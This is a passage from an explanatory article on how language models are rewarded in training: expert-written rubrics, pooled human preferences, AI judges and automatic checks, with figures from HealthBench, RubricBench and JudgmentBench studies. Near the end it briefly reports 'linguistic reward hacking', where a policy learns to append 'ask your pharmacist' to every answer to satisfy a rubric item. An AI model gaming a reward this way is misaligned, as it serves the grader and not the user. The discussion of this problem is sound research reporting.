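| Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids calling the combination safe for everyone | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Advises asking a pharmacist or doctor | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Takes fewer than 50 words | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward | | 0.3 / 2.9 = 0.10 | 2.6 / 2.9 = 0.90 |

Two of the three raters in the original example preferred A, but A loses under the rubric. Brevity would need a weight above 2.6 for A to win. Anyone who disagrees with the result can see which rubric item caused it, which isn't possible with a preference label.

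Whoever writes the rubric, in this case the pharmacist, now has all the influence. If the author wrongly believed that the combination was harmless, and replaced the first two items with an essential one requiring the answer to say so, A would get 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65 and B would get 0.35. No other rater's vote could offset the mistake, and a careful grader would apply the mistaken item every time.

Developers can guard against this by having several people write the rubric, but then they have to combine their views. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two annotators drafted criteria independently. Before anyone graded an answer, a senior reviewer kept only the criteria with consensus and removed subjective ones. If only one annotator knew that an answer needed a particular warning, that criterion might be dropped.

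### Training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues tested rubric rewards on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored them as the judge, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. The researchers measured the results on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. In every row of the table, the judge gave each answer a single rating from 1 to 10, and the rows differ only in the help the judge received.

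| What the AI judge could see | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

Rubrics clearly worked better than an unguided judge, and those written by a model that could see a reference answer worked as well as the physicians'. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for the prompt. However, the test also used rubrics, which favors models trained on them. None of these rewards came from a reward model trained on human preference labels, so the experiment doesn't show that rubrics beat pooling.

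The variant in the table, in which the judge reads the items and then gives one overall rating, did better overall than the weighted average in the formula, which the researchers describe as brittle. But it loses some of the transparency that draws people to rubrics, because nobody can tell how much weight the judge gave to the warning and how much to brevity.

*LexReward* (2026), a system for Chinese legal answers, is closer to ordinary RLHF. Because rubric scores are often tied, it uses them to build pairs with a winner and a loser. It trains a separate Bradley–Terry reward model on these pairs for each of three qualities, then merges the three models into one. A win by 0.90 to 0.10 gets the same label as a win by 0.55 to 0.50, so the label loses the size of the difference, as it does with human choices.

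### How far experts agree on a rubric

Deciding whether an answer meets a written criterion still takes judgement. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 such decisions by 186 physicians. Most cases were marked by two physicians, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

Much of the 77.5% agreement could arise by chance, because physicians marked a criterion as met 77% of the time. Two people marking criteria at random at that rate would disagree in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of cases. Cohen's κ is therefore only about 1 − 0.225/0.354 = 0.36, lower than the 0.41 for trained writers judging the quality of prompted AI prose.

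Differences in physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and discarding the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 points, so weighting raters by reliability would achieve very little here. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the prompt was vague or left something out, compared with 13.4% where the medical facts themselves were uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was. Physicians might disagree, for example, when a user doesn't say which blood-pressure tablets they take, and asking the user would do more to resolve this than adding a third physician. Even so, missing information accounts for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician marked the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the rest is random error.

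In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubrics directly with preference labels. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to carry out each of 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. Fifty-one practising lawyers then either scored the three results for each task with an expert's rubric or compared them in pairs.

The lawyers identified the better result in 66.9% of pairwise comparisons, against 54.2% when the researchers compared rubric scores. Comparing took a median of 1.9 minutes, and scoring took 4.7. About three quarters of item-by-item comparisons between two results were ties, so most rubric items didn't distinguish the levels.

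Averaging worked well for the pairwise choices. Each pair of levels within a task had about 17 choices, and Condorcet's formula gives a majority of 17 raters, each right 66.9% of the time, a 93% chance of being right. Consistent with this, the ranking from the pooled choices had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for pooled rubric scores.

But part of this success may come from a shared bias toward longer work. The better results were usually longer, and when the researchers reversed which one was longer, they estimated that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance. If that applied to all the comparisons, the lawyers' accuracy without that share would be about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54%. Yang and colleagues note that thorough legal work may have to be longer, so the association isn't necessarily an error. Their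 "correct" order also came from instructions to a model, and those instructions may not match what makes legal work good in practice.

### AI judges and written principles

An AI judge takes a prompt, one or more answers and some written principles, and returns a choice or a score. The two main kinds of instruction are constitutions and rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a constitution as a statement of general principles and a rubric as an application of those principles to one prompt. For instance, the principle "Don't cause harm" would become the rubric item "warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure".

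An AI judge applies the same written criteria to every answer without fatigue. Gunjal and colleagues found that adding a rubric brought judges of every size closer to human preferences, and the smallest judges gained the most. A judge's scores still vary randomly, but averaging reduces that variation. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained a judge to write a critique before scoring, and averaging 32 of its scores raised its accuracy on JudgeBench from 75.1% to 78.6%.

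But 32 opinions from one model share that model's biases. *RubricBench* measures how serious these can be, using 1,147 pairs of answers left after the researchers filtered out easy ones. In many pairs, the worse answer is at least 50% longer than the better one, has neater formatting or sounds more confident. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human verdict in 40.2% of cases, which is worse than guessing, though judges would do much better on ordinary pairs. Systems that first wrote their own rubric reached about 58%, and human-written rubrics added another 27 points. So the models could apply good criteria fairly well but often failed to think of them. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks, even if the prompt doesn't mention them.

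AI judges also have biases that a human crowd doesn't. Wang, Zeng and colleagues note that GPT-4 prefers its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. A self-consistent judge may also disagree with experts. In Yang and colleagues' study, the correlation between the lawyers' and GPT-5.4's rankings was 0.38 for pairwise comparisons and 0.20 for rubrics. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini had higher correlations with the lawyers, 0.61 and 0.24. These figures are imprecise because each task had only three quality levels, but they give no reason to assume that a stronger model is a better substitute for an expert.

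The HealthBench results look more favourable. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another, with both rates between 55% and 75%. That makes it a reasonable substitute for an additional physician, but it doesn't settle cases where physicians disagree.

When a judge model replaces raters, the new labels no longer come from a vote among people. But developers usually train the judge on human preferences, so its judgments still reflect an earlier round of pooling. Where the judge is wrong, a human crowd would at least produce some dissenting labels. Shan and Shao also list "linguistic reward hacking" as an open problem. For example, a policy could learn to add "ask your pharmacist" to every answer because the words satisfy a criterion.

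### Automatic checks

In mathematics and code, a program can often grade the model's output. It checks the final answer against a known solution or a set of tests, and the reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. Gunjal and colleagues point out that this is a rubric with a single item of weight 1.

No vote is needed for automatic checks because their scores don't depend on anyone's opinion. An elegant solution with the wrong result scores 0 even if nine out of ten raters prefer it. Raters' random errors, gaps in expertise and taste for confident wording can affect the reward only through mistakes in the reference solution or the tests.

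However, an automatic check can give full marks to a model that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise such reasoning. It also describes a system that used automatic checks for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended ones, and did better than with either reward alone. Code tests don't measure whether a colleague could read the program, which is one of the qualities HelpSteer3's engineers had to judge.

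Much of what people ask a chatbot for has nothing to check the response against. Wang, Zeng and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, whose pace and creativity no program can verify. Tone is also hard to check, because the same sentence can comfort one reader and irritate another. Advice often depends on what the user cares about and on facts they haven't mentioned.

Some outcomes that look like automatic checks don't reliably measure the quality of a response. Yang and colleagues explain that a strong legal brief can lose because of bad facts or a judge's preferences, and a weak one can win when the law is clearly on its side. On contested questions, whoever chooses the reference answer decides which side the check rewards. If a developer stores 1957 as the year of Malaysia's independence, an exact-match check gives 0 to an answer of 1963, and the data contains no minority vote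 to show that anyone would object.

### What developers disclose

Developers that use automatic checks still collect human feedback. Wang, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2025 that papers on training with these checks stress the need for human feedback where answers are hard to verify. They also noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to annotate data, despite having the strongest models.

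Anthropic says people still choose between answers. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policies, lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as tasks for crowd workers. The rest of the quoted passage covers fair pay and safe workplaces, but not how many people do this work, what they know, how many of them judge each pair or how Anthropic combines their choices. The later card for Claude Opus 5 also lists preference selection.

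OpenAI discloses less. Its training summary for GPT-6 Astra lists experienced professionals but doesn't mention preference labels. The professionals may have compared answers, or instead written rubrics, reference answers or test problems.
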